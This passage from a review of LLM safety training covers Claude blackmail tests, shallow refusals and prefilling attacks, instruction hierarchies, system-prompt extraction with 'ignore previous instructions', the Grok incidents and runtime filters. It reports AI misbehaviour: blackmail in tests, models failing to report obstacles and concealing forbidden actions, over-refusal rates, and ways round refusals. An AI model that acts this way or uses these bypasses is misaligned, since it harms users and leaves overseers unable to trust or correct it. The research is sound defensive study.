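They also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, much as Tice's team did with accounts of well-behaved AI. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the documents were unrelated to blackmail. The advantage of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. The model also improved faster on the dilemmas when the team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to its ordinary safety exercises, even though it never needed the tools.

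Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in these tests. The result is weaker evidence of safe behaviour in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 than in later models, because Anthropic trained those two on close copies of the dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did. The later models' results are also uncertain, because Anthropic published the blackmail scenario in 2025 and their pre-training data may have included descriptions of it.

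It is also unclear how far the lesson applies to requests from users. The dilemmas test whether Claude will do wrong on its own initiative, not whether it will tell a stranger how to make a poison. Kim and Kim's results with specific reasons suggest that explanations also help with user requests, but mainly by reducing needless refusals. Their models refused nearly all direct harmful requests whether or not the training data gave a reason.

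## Why trained refusals are fragile

A model that refuses nearly every direct request for harmful information usually still has that information. Safety tuning mostly makes the model less likely to start giving it. Researchers have found evidence for this by examining a model's weights and internal activity before and after tuning, and by comparing tuned and base models token by token as they answer.

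### Bypassed, not removed

In January 2024, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced the source of toxic language in GPT2-medium, a version of OpenAI's early model. Each of its 24 layers has a block that adds 4,096 stored vectors to the model's internal state, in amounts that depend on the text so far:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i).$$

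Here $x$ is the internal state, $v_i$ is a stored vector and $k_i$ is its trigger. The function $\sigma$ keeps $m_i$ close to zero unless $x$ points in roughly the same direction as $k_i$. Once triggered, a stored vector makes certain words more probable.

The team trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, then searched for vectors stored in the model that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's. One made swear words more likely, and another did the same for words like "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting the swearing vector as the model generated text cut its toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

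Next they applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. Training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. But the weights hardly changed. The cosine similarity between old and new weights (1 means the same direction) was above 0.99 throughout the model, and the toxic vectors were still there.

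Lee and colleagues studied a model trained to avoid toxic language. The training had made many tiny changes across the model's layers, which together shifted its internal state away from the triggers for the vectors that promote such language. When the researchers reactivated those vectors, the model produced toxic language again.

Lee's team studied swearing in GPT-2, a 2019 model, so their findings may not carry over to knowledge of how to make a weapon in newer models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a more relevant experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions fell from 100% to 48.1% when the prompt stated a harmful intent. Damping a single internal feature linked to refusal raised it to 93%, so the information was still in the model. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, but it fits what Lee's team found.

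### A few words deep

If tuning leaves the knowledge in place, it matters where in an answer the tuning takes effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this by giving a tuned model and its base model the same harmful request and the same harmful answer, and comparing their predictions at every position. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for position $k$ is

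$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over every token that could come next. If the two models make identical predictions, $D_k$ is zero.

Suppose the next token can only comply or refuse. At the first position, the base model gives compliance a probability of 0.9 and the tuned model gives it 0.01, so the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities twenty tokens later are 0.95 and 0.90 respectively, the divergence is only about 0.02. In this example, tuning makes the model very unlikely to start a harmful answer but does little to stop one already under way.

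Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The two versions' token predictions differed much more over the first few tokens of a response than later on. They call this shallow safety alignment.

The tuned models' refusals also tended to begin with the same few words. Llama's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers therefore started answers with such openings and had the base models, which had no safety tuning, continue them.

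| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama 2 7B, harmful answers (%) | Gemma 7B, harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When their answers were made to begin with an apology and a refusal, the base models gave harmful answers about as rarely as models with full safety tuning. They had learned in pre-training that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to help. A safety-tuned model can therefore score well on ordinary tests just because tuning has made those few opening words likely.

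### Why training settles for the opening

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training cuts the probability of the first token of a harmful answer to one in a million, the whole answer becomes at least that unlikely, even if every later token is as probable as before. The usual objectives don't reward the model for spreading this reduction over the later tokens.

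The training data do not encourage a model to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that a person might plausibly write, and people don't normally write half a burglary guide and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, once the model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, there are almost no harmful beginnings to penalise.

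Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest on tokens in the example answer that the model doesn't expect. The push on the correct token's score, from which the model calculates the token's probability, is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. A base model may not expect "I apologize" in reply to a request for a burglary guide, but after "I apologize, but I" it already expects "cannot", so most of the learning happens in the first few words. Lyu and colleagues prove that the same holds for DPO, provided the later tokens become almost certain.

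In practice, base models are far from certain about the later words of a refusal. On 256 harmful requests, the probability that base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to about 0.5. Lyu and colleagues point out that this is high for ordinary prose, which can nearly always continue in several ways. Still, at a probability of 0.5, training pushes the model half as hard as it could, so the proof probably explains only part of the effect. The later words of a refusal also have a more basic limitation as training material, since they teach the model how to continue a refusal but not how to abandon a harmful answer.

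*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, that early tokens get stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction. But this would apply to any training on text, so it explains little about refusals in particular.

### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues proposed adding the missing examples as "safety recovery" examples, in which the answer begins with harmful text, breaks off and switches to a refusal. For the earlier request for a fake bank message, the answer might contain the first few words of the message, followed by "I can't help with this". Neither human writers nor the model would normally produce such text because it reads oddly.

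They built 256 triplets of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and mixed them with ordinary requests $x'$ and answers $y'$. Training minimised

$$-0.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;-\; 0.8\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the examples and $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half of the time $k$ was 0, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model learns to turn back without learning to write the harmful beginning. The ordinary answers came from the original model, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

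Recovery training made the chat version of Llama 2 7B much less likely to continue a harmful answer that had been started for it. Given the first five tokens of such an answer, the original model went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. The retrained model did almost as well on ordinary requests, beating an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, compared with 51.8% for the original. One automated attack that did not supply any of the answer still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. Recovery training evidently helped against more than the kind of attack it covered, but it was far from a complete defence.

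In October 2025, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested recovery training with much longer harmful beginnings. After 500 tokens, an ordinary Gemma 2 9B chat model refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four test sets. A version with recovery training refused in 47% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training merely moves the point of failure deeper into the answer. That seems slightly harsh on a method that raised refusals from almost nothing to about half, though a safeguard that fails half the time is clearly not enough. (They counted a refusal only if a typical phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed a few answers that changed course less obviously.)

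The same team found that models can still recognise harm in the middle of a harmful answer. Partway through an answer, they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at that point. It distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. A similar classifier using the state at the last ordinary token was considerably less accurate. The marker normally comes just before a refusal, which may be why harm is so easy to detect there.

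Zhang and colleagues turned this into a defence that checks the model's internal state at intervals and stops the answer if the classifier detects harm. It caught nearly all harmful continuations up to 2,500 tokens deep without changing the model's weights. But the check runs alongside the model, so it protects users only if the service's operator has installed it.

Others have tried to extend the effect of training itself further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports on a staged form of preference training. Across three models, its total suppression of unsafe text over the first 128 tokens was about three times that of standard DPO. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale, so the improvement extended beyond the opening. The staged training also made the models more resistant when an answer had already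 begun with unsafe text.

### Making the opening a decision

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, a study from October 2026, Ma, Liu and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They accept that the short opening of an answer largely determines the rest, and try to make that opening more useful than an apology. Their model first writes a brief assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm. It then writes a decision to comply or refuse before replying.

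The decision is an explicit word, so a program can check it. The researchers generated training conversations from requests they already knew to be harmful or harmless. In one version of reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for writing the right decision and following it with a reply. Another version used a judge model to score the reply and let the trained model redirect the user to something safe.

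The team was mainly concerned with long conversations in which no single message looks dangerous. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure (%) | Original model | Trained with the rule | Trained with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five tests | 59.9 | 90.4 | 92.9 |
| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0 | 58.5 | 71.1 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 10.0 | 20.4 | 21.6 |
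| Over-refusal on XSB, a second test | 30.0 | 54.4 | 50.0 |

The loss of helpfulness, which Ma and colleagues call modest, looks larger than that, because over-refusal doubled on one test and the model refused about half of the harmless prompts on the other. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the results don't show how the model would do against an attacker who adapted to its answers.

The researchers used the same divergence measure as Qi's team to compare the model before and after training, with the same instructions each time. The differences were spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The training had therefore moved the effect from a stock phrase to reasoning about the request, without making safety much deeper in Qi's sense. When the researchers removed the decision but kept the assessment, the model became less safe than the original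 against human-written attacks.

The decision seems to control the rest of the reply. Setting it to "refuse" produced a safe reply every time, even before training, and overwriting it could make replies less safe. A wrong decision can therefore spoil the whole answer, much as a bad opening does in an ordinary model.

### What is known of newer models

Lee's and Qi's experiments used models from 2019 to 2024, and developers have changed their safety training a good deal since then. Ma and colleagues describe current models as highly reliable at refusing direct harmful requests, but much less so when the request is spread over a conversation. Determined users can still get harmful answers from models trained to refuse.

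Zhang's 2025 tests provide the most direct evidence that refusals in newer models are shallow. OpenAI's gpt-oss refused nearly all of one set of harmful requests when it wrote its own opening, but fewer than 10% when the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer were already written for it. Claude Sonnet 4 was more robust to short openings, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. With the repeated marker, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens, so it could apparently still judge the content correctly.

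Both models are more than a year old, and outsiders can't repeat Qi's comparison on the latest Claude or GPT models because it requires the weights of both the base and tuned models. Many newer models also reason before they reply. This could spread the effect of safety training over the reasoning, as in Ma's experiment, or it could move the vulnerable opening earlier. In June 2026, Li and colleagues, who developed safety reflection pre-training, still described deep alignment as unsolved.

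### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Models also refuse when they don't have an answer. A chatbot might say it cannot provide a phone number because the person doesn't exist, or because the person is real and entitled to privacy. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether the two kinds of refusal work the same way inside a model.

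They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in each set asks about something made up or unknowable, and another asks for something unsafe. Each has a nearly identical partner that the model can properly answer. For the unsafe prompts, the researchers calculated the average difference in the model's internal state,

$$d_{\text{safety}} = \frac{1}{213} \sum_{i=1}^{213} \big[ h(x_i^{\text{unsafe}}) - h(x_i^{\text{safe}}) \big],$$

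where $h$ is the state at the end of the prompt, just before the reply. They calculated $d_{\text{ignorance}}$ from the other pairs in the same way. If the two directions were unrelated, their cosine similarity would be about 0. In the layer where they were most alike, it was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested, which were versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate at recognising refusals from ignorance, but one trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues think safety refusals rely more on a general mechanism for declining, while refusals from ignorance depend more on a separate judgement about whether the question has an answer.

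The reason for refusing became distinct only in the last few layers. In those layers, the shared direction made words like "sorry" more likely, and the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. Son's team calls this "commit-then-specify" because a general tendency to refuse forms before the specific reason does. Pushing the internal state along either direction generally made the models refuse harmless prompts too, though the effect was much weaker in Gemma than in Llama.

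The finding helps to explain why refusals are fragile. If a safety refusal depends largely on a general tendency to decline, weakening that tendency can lead the model to answer, whatever it has learned about the particular danger. A model that lacks the information would still be unable to answer accurately.

The order of training could also matter for developers who want a model to admit ignorance more often. When researchers trained models for safety before training them to admit ignorance, the models' general ability fell substantially. The reverse order largely avoided this.

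The experiment used unusually clear cases. Son and colleagues kept only sets of prompts in which all six models refused and answered as intended, and every prompt was a single message. The shared mechanism may differ for the ambiguous requests on which models are least consistent. The measurements were also taken just before the reply, so part of what the two refusals share may be preparation to say "sorry".

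### Learning the examples instead of the principle

A model can also fail to refuse because it never learned to extend its refusals to a new kind of situation. Bianchi's models, for instance, responded differently to questions and instructions on the same harmful subject. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Alignment training here includes teaching refusals, but also training a model to be honest and to behave well when it works on its own.

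*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains a change in the team's research plans, so the remark is a general judgement and not the result of one experiment. But Anthropic can examine its own models in ways outsiders can't, and it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness. The same post mentions that, despite their training, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal actions they were not allowed to take.

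Safety training can produce improvements that carry over to new situations. As described earlier, Kutasov's team got broader improvements by training on reasons than by training on close copies of a test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits lasting several messages, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

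These results show that training can generalise when researchers have a good test of the problem and look for methods that carry over. But the agents already had public tests for each of the ten failures. Lindsey's concern also covers behaviour in situations the developer did not think to test, where there is no score to improve.

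## Hidden system prompts

The system prompt is quick to edit, and Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* that it may be the only way an operator (a company that builds a product on somebody else's model) can change how the model behaves. A prompt typically sets the chatbot's role and tone, lists subjects to avoid, gives the date and describes any tools the model can use.

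### Where the prompt gets its authority

To the model, the system prompt is simply more text. The service joins the prompt $s$ and the user's message $u$ into one sequence, with markers showing where each begins, and the model predicts its answer from the whole of it:

$$p_\theta(y_t \mid s, u, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Nothing in this formula ranks $s$ above $u$. The ranking comes from post-training on conversations in which the two conflict.

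In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced training that teaches a model to prioritise instructions by their source. They ranked the system prompt first, the user second, and text from tools such as web search last. In some training examples the instructions agreed. For instance, the team split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish across the levels and trained the model to satisfy every part. In other examples the instructions conflicted, and the team trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

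Training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way made it 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt. It also made the model over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), which the training examples had not covered. However, the training caused some over-refusal, with the model sometimes ignoring or declining harmless requests.

Models can't apply the ranking mechanically, because whether a message is an instruction depends on the conversation. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an office assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. When the assistant opens an email, the same words may be only information in one conversation and a request to send the details in another. The assistant should not follow that request.

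Handling user messages that conflict with the system prompt is partly a reasoning problem, and *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) treats it as one. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user messages in the training data to conflict with the system prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model being trained for working out which instructions clashed before it answered. The model should reject only the part of a request that breaks the rules and help with the rest.

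### How often the prompt prevails

The public results are not very reassuring. IHEval, a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues, used 3,538 examples to compare how models behave when instructions agree and when they conflict. Every model tested did much worse when they conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. In *Control Illusion*, also from 2025, Geng and colleagues found that models often failed to follow the system prompt even in trivial disputes about formatting. Attributing an instruction to an expert or an authority affected the models more than putting it in the system prompt did.

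The leading commercial models seem to do better. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in August 2025, both handled conflicts between system and user messages well and kept secrets in the prompt about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models. All of these models are now more than a year old. The tests are also simpler than much of the work models now do. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval supplies ready-made tool calls and results, so the model never has to choose and run a tool itself.

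Two papers describe weaknesses that may persist in newer models. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can give the user's request too much weight internally and so comply with an unsafe request that the system prompt forbids. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn a fixed set of fewer than five priority levels, and it isn't clear that they can handle more. An agent at a large company might receive instructions from the model's developer, the operator, a department, a manager and several other agents, which is more sources than those levels can rank separately.

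A long conversation can also dilute the prompt. A 500-token prompt makes up half of a 1,000-token context but only 1% of a 50,000-token one. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues found that the chatbots Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Newer models cope with much longer contexts, but an operator should still test a prompt in long conversations as well as on opening questions.

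### Rules for one product

System prompts work well for adapting one model to many products. The instructions for a children's tutor would be wrong for a medical assistant, and no developer could train a separate model for every customer.

System prompt rules are easy to write, but they can easily block more than the operator intended. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives the example of an operator who instructs a model to avoid content about real public figures. A user then asks for help with a homework essay about Taylor Swift. The operator was probably worried about fake scandals, not homework, but a model that faithfully gives the system prompt priority will enforce the rule as written and refuse.

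OpenAI used instructions to mitigate a flaw in GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, Sol, when it released them in November 2026. In two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to report obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the highlights of OpenAI's system card, which include the same problem. Such an omission can be worse than the failure itself, because someone who relies on the model's report may not discover for weeks that the work is incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

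This is an improvement for people who use Codex, but the tendency is still in the model's weights. A company that builds its own coding agent on GPT-6.2 Astra would have to find out about the problem and write similar instructions itself.

A company can change a prompt within minutes only if the prompt is on its own servers. Codex ships some of its instructions inside the program that users install. In *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, a change request in Codex's public code repository, sayan-oai explains that OpenAI had updated the instructions for GPT-5.6 in the main version, while the stable release still contained the old ones. Users of the stable release had to wait for the next hotfix.

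Developers also need to revisit their prompts when the model changes. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that the model writes more briefly than its predecessor by default, so OpenAI suggests that developers reconsider prompts asking it to be concise, which might now make it too terse. OpenAI had already advised developers in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* to review old instructions because they can clutter the context. Safety rules presumably need the same review, since a warning that corrected one model's carelessness could make a more cautious successor refuse too much.

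### Training a model to apply new principles

Ordinary training teaches a model a fixed set of values but does not ensure that it will also follow whatever the operator adds in the prompt. Bell, Zhang and their colleagues have tried two ways to make models follow these additions more reliably.

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) involves no training. The model reads a list of principles, drafts an answer, and scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score is below 3, it criticises and revises the draft. In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family, and the principles cover balance, clarifying questions and the limits of the assistant's role. The method works because models are better at spotting a breach in an existing answer than at avoiding one while writing. It was especially good at reducing rare but serious breaches, which hardly affect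 an average score.

The second method, Reflect-Reasoning, trains the model to do this checking in a single response. Bell and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated examples of drafting, criticism and revision, most of which GPT-4.1 had written. In reinforcement learning, a judge model rewarded revisions that improved on the draft. The judge also checked that the drafts were no worse than the original model's, since a model could otherwise earn rewards by writing a bad draft and fixing it.

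Each training example came with a random selection from 125 principles, so that the models would learn to apply principles in general instead of memorising a particular list. In tests on principles the models had not seen, a judge preferred their answers to those of models with an ordinary system prompt in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. The advantage held for medical and financial principles, though the training covered neither field.

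These percentages measure how often a model's answer was judged better, not how often it obeyed the principles. A model could win 90% of comparisons by following the principles slightly more closely each time. Model judges also supplied the rewards in training, so some of the gain may come from learning what such judges rate highly, although the researchers checked the test judge against human opinion. The more useful finding for safety is that overall refusal rates hardly changed, while refusals more often included a principled explanation and an alternative. Giving the models harmful principles also did not appear to undo their existing safety training.

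### Stricter, but not more discerning

An operator can nearly always write a prompt that makes a model refuse more. Whether the prompt also makes it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones is a separate question, and signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to perception, offers a way to answer it. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

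$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.98)$ is about 2. Discriminability, $d'$, is high when the model refuses the right requests. Response bias, $c$, is low when it refuses readily, rightly or not.

The title of a November 2026 study, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, states its main finding. The study tested prompts ranging from vague ones, such as an instruction to respect the instruction hierarchy, to explicit ones that also specified what to do in a conflict. One explicit prompt told the model to refuse to override the rules but carry on with any safe part of the task.

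The earlier figures for Claude Fable 5.1 could fit this pattern. With the claude.ai prompt, harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, and needless refusals rose from none to 0.34%. A needless refusal rate of zero makes $d'$ infinite, so suppose that the model without the prompt would really refuse one benign request in 10,000, which a test could miss. If every harmless response to a harmful request counts as a refusal, $d'$ is about 5.3 with and without the prompt, while the prompt lowers $c$ from about 1.05 to 0.05. On that assumption, the whole improvement came from a greater readiness to refuse. If the true rate without the prompt was higher than one in 10,000, the prompt also made the model better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

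A change in bias can still be useful. The children's homework service has good reason to accept more needless refusals than the agricultural college does. An operator who wants fewer errors of both kinds will probably need better training or a separate classifier.

### Two accidents with Grok

Training a chatbot to follow its system prompt makes it follow bad prompts as well as good ones. Elon Musk's company xAI demonstrated this twice in 2025 with its chatbot Grok, which replies to people publicly on the social network X.

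On 14 May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI announced that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15am Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees changing them without review and set up a team to monitor the bot day and night.

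On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology four days later, xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. The update had restored some old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said these instructions had led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its values and echo extremist posts, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

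That last claim seems too generous to the model. The instructions called for bluntness and a matching tone, and most well-trained chatbots would not have responded to them by praising Hitler. The prompt evidently triggered the behaviour, since Grok had not been posting like this a few days earlier, but a model with firmer safety training might have followed the same instructions and only been rude. Outsiders also have only xAI's account of what happened inside the company.

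The July failure came less than two months after xAI promised stricter review. Reviewing edits to a prompt may not help if other code can add text to it afterwards. An operator needs to check the complete text that reaches the model and test the chatbot's behaviour after every change.

### Should prompts be secret?

Operators have ordinary commercial reasons for hiding their prompts. A good prompt takes time to write, and a competitor could copy it in seconds. A list of forbidden subjects may also help users look for gaps in it, and some instructions would embarrass the operator if customers read them.

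Keeping a prompt secret is difficult because it is part of the model's input for every answer. In February 2023 a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its prompt by asking it to ignore previous instructions. Wallace's results show that hierarchy training makes this harder, but a determined user can try thousands of wordings and needs only one to work.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, advised in 2025 that developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Passwords and access keys therefore don't belong in the prompt. Suppose a bank's chatbot can look up any account, and its prompt forbids it to discuss one customer's account with another. A user who gets the model to break that rule can read other people's balances. The bank should instead make the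 database return only the logged-in customer's account.

Publishing the system prompt harms an operator much less if nothing important depends on its secrecy. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its claude.ai site and mobile apps since August 2024. Users can see whether an odd behaviour is deliberate, and researchers can compare versions and link a change in behaviour to an edit. OpenAI also publishes its instructions for Codex as part of the Codex code.

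Published prompts may be incomplete, though. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in May 2025 that Anthropic's left out the instructions for tools such as web search, which can be longer than the rest of the prompt. xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts at the time of the July incident, but it said the harmful instructions came from old code elsewhere in the system. Readers also have to trust that a published prompt is the one in use.

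### The same model without the prompt

Anthropic states that its published prompts don't apply to its API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to the model. API customers write their own system prompt or leave it out. The app may also have other safeguards that the API lacks, so a test of one can give a wrong impression of the other.

A dispute about hidden system prompts arose just before the US midterm elections in November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, had commissioned a study of seven AI services, including Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that the researchers had collected 151,872 answers to voters' questions about 63 close races by late October. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead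 voters* (McQue, 2026), published by the American public radio network NPR, reported that 14% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, with rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes the NPR story, reports that 5.9% of answers contained errors serious enough to mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

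Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. The prompt it published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, included the result of the 2024 presidential election. A program using the developer interface would not have supplied that result unless its maker had added it. But if the web results were comparable, missing safeguards can't account for most of the errors. A prompt can direct voters to official websites, but it is unlikely to contain the registration deadline for every district. To give those deadlines, the model needs up-to-date sources and has to read them correctly.

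Meta made this objection when Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* criticised answers from Llama 2. It replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that its public chatbot, Meta AI, had directed people to authoritative information. Researchers who ran a similar test in early 2024 acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots.

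The objection is fair when testers claim to describe what the public sees in the company's own app. It is a weaker defence of the model, because people also use these models in other companies' products, where the model's maker doesn't write the prompt. The simplest remedy is for testers to ask both versions the same questions and publish the error rates separately.

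## Keyword and classifier filters around the model

A system prompt works only if the model follows it. A runtime filter works separately from the model, so it can stop an answer that the model would otherwise give.

### Four kinds of filter

| Filter | What it reads | When it can act | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | The words of a message | Before the answer, or on the text as it appears | Almost none |
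| Small text classifier | Usually one message or passage | Before or after the answer | Small |
| Language model as judge | The whole conversation | Before, during or after the answer | Up to as much as the chatbot itself |
| Activation probe | The chatbot's internal activity | While the chatbot reads and writes | Almost none |

Word lists block some harmless messages and miss some harmful ones. A list containing "kill" and "poison" would block a gardener who asks, "How do I kill aphids without poisoning the bees?" but let through someone who asks, "What could I put in my husband's tea so that he never wakes up?" Adding "husband" and "tea" to the list would catch that question but also block many harmless ones. Word lists work better for text with a fixed form, such as a password that the chatbot must never print.

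A small text classifier learns from labelled examples how words combine, so it would probably classify both questions correctly. The Perspective API, which researchers used to find toxic training text, is one example. But a classifier that reads one message at a time may miss a plan that a user spreads over several.

A language model used as a judge can read the whole conversation and apply written rules to it, but this is expensive. Checking everything with a judge about as capable as the chatbot could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

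An activation probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses work the chatbot has already done. It multiplies the chatbot's internal activity at each token by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. However, a probe needs access to the chatbot's internals, which an operator who rents a model through an API doesn't have.

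Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In tests by Kramár's team, the best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But long inputs caused errors, because a simple probe averages its score over all the tokens. For example, if harmful tokens score 5, harmless ones score −1, and the probe flags any average above 0, it will flag a 100-token message containing twenty harmful tokens, which averages 0.2. It will miss the same twenty tokens in a 10,000-token document, where the average is about −0.99.

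Kramár and colleagues got better results on long inputs by scoring each one on its highest-scoring token or short stretch of text instead of the average. They also let the probe decide the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a judge. Sending 8% of prompts to the judge gave a lower error rate than using either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Neither change helped much against attackers who adapt to the filter.

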